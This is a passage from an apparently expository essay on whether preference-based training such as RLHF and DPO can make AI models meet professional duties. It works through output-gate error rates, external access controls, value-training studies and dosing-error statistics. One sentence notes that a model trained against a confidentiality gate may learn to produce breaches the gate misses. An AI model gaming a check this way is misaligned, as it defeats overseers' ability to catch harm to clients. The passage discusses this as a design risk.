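Whoever sets the gate's threshold again faces the trade-off. Suppose one reply in 1,000 would breach confidentiality, and the gate catches 95% of breaches but also blocks 2% of harmless replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it stops 95 breaches, lets five through and blocks 1,998 harmless replies. A stricter gate would catch more breaches but also block more harmless replies. If the developer also trains the model against the gate, the model may learn to write the kinds of breach that the gate misses.

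Some requirements are easier to enforce outside the model. If a law firm's assistant can open only the files of the client it is serving, it can't reveal anyone else's, whatever behaviour its reward model scores highly. A lender can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions, although it would also have to check for details, such as a postcode, that reveal sex or race indirectly. Neither method depends on annotators' preferences. No equivalent rule covers every diagnosis, so a clinic still needs clinical judgment, along with automatic checks on limits such as maximum doses.

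### Whether broader preference data would be enough

Defenders of preference data can reply that these failures come from using the wrong comparisons. HH-RLHF covers general helpfulness and harmlessness, so nobody should expect it to teach a lender's duties. A developer could tell annotators the model's role, hire professionals, and write pairs in which one reply violates a duty and the other fulfills it.

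The experiment with values from Anthropic's constitution supports this reply. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with DPO on comparisons selected for one value, the model consistently followed that value more often, so comparisons can evidently teach a chosen standard. But the researchers chose the value first, and the AI judge then sorted the comparisons by it. In a field such as law, the profession's rules would replace that value, and the comparisons would teach the model to apply them.

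Adding comparisons for one duty can also change how a model handles others. Liu and colleagues measured how training on each value affected the rest, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Measurements of the model's internal activity while it applied the values predicted them better, with correlations of up to 0.45. A developer who adds comparisons about confidentiality therefore can't tell from the definition of confidentiality whether the model will also become less willing to refer patients, and has to test for that.

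The combination of duties matters too. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted text opposing those values into the models' conversations. Models tended to keep to their values better when the values in their set had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). Conflicting duties may therefore be harder to keep under pressure, though the study used only one small model and random sets of values.

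Even if the training data is suitable, someone has to check that the model meets the requirement. If a model makes no dangerous dosing errors in 30,000 independent tests that resemble real use, a hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000. Borgohain and Mariathas cite OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions. If each asked one dosing question, an error rate of one in 10,000 would still produce more than 4,000 dangerous answers a day.
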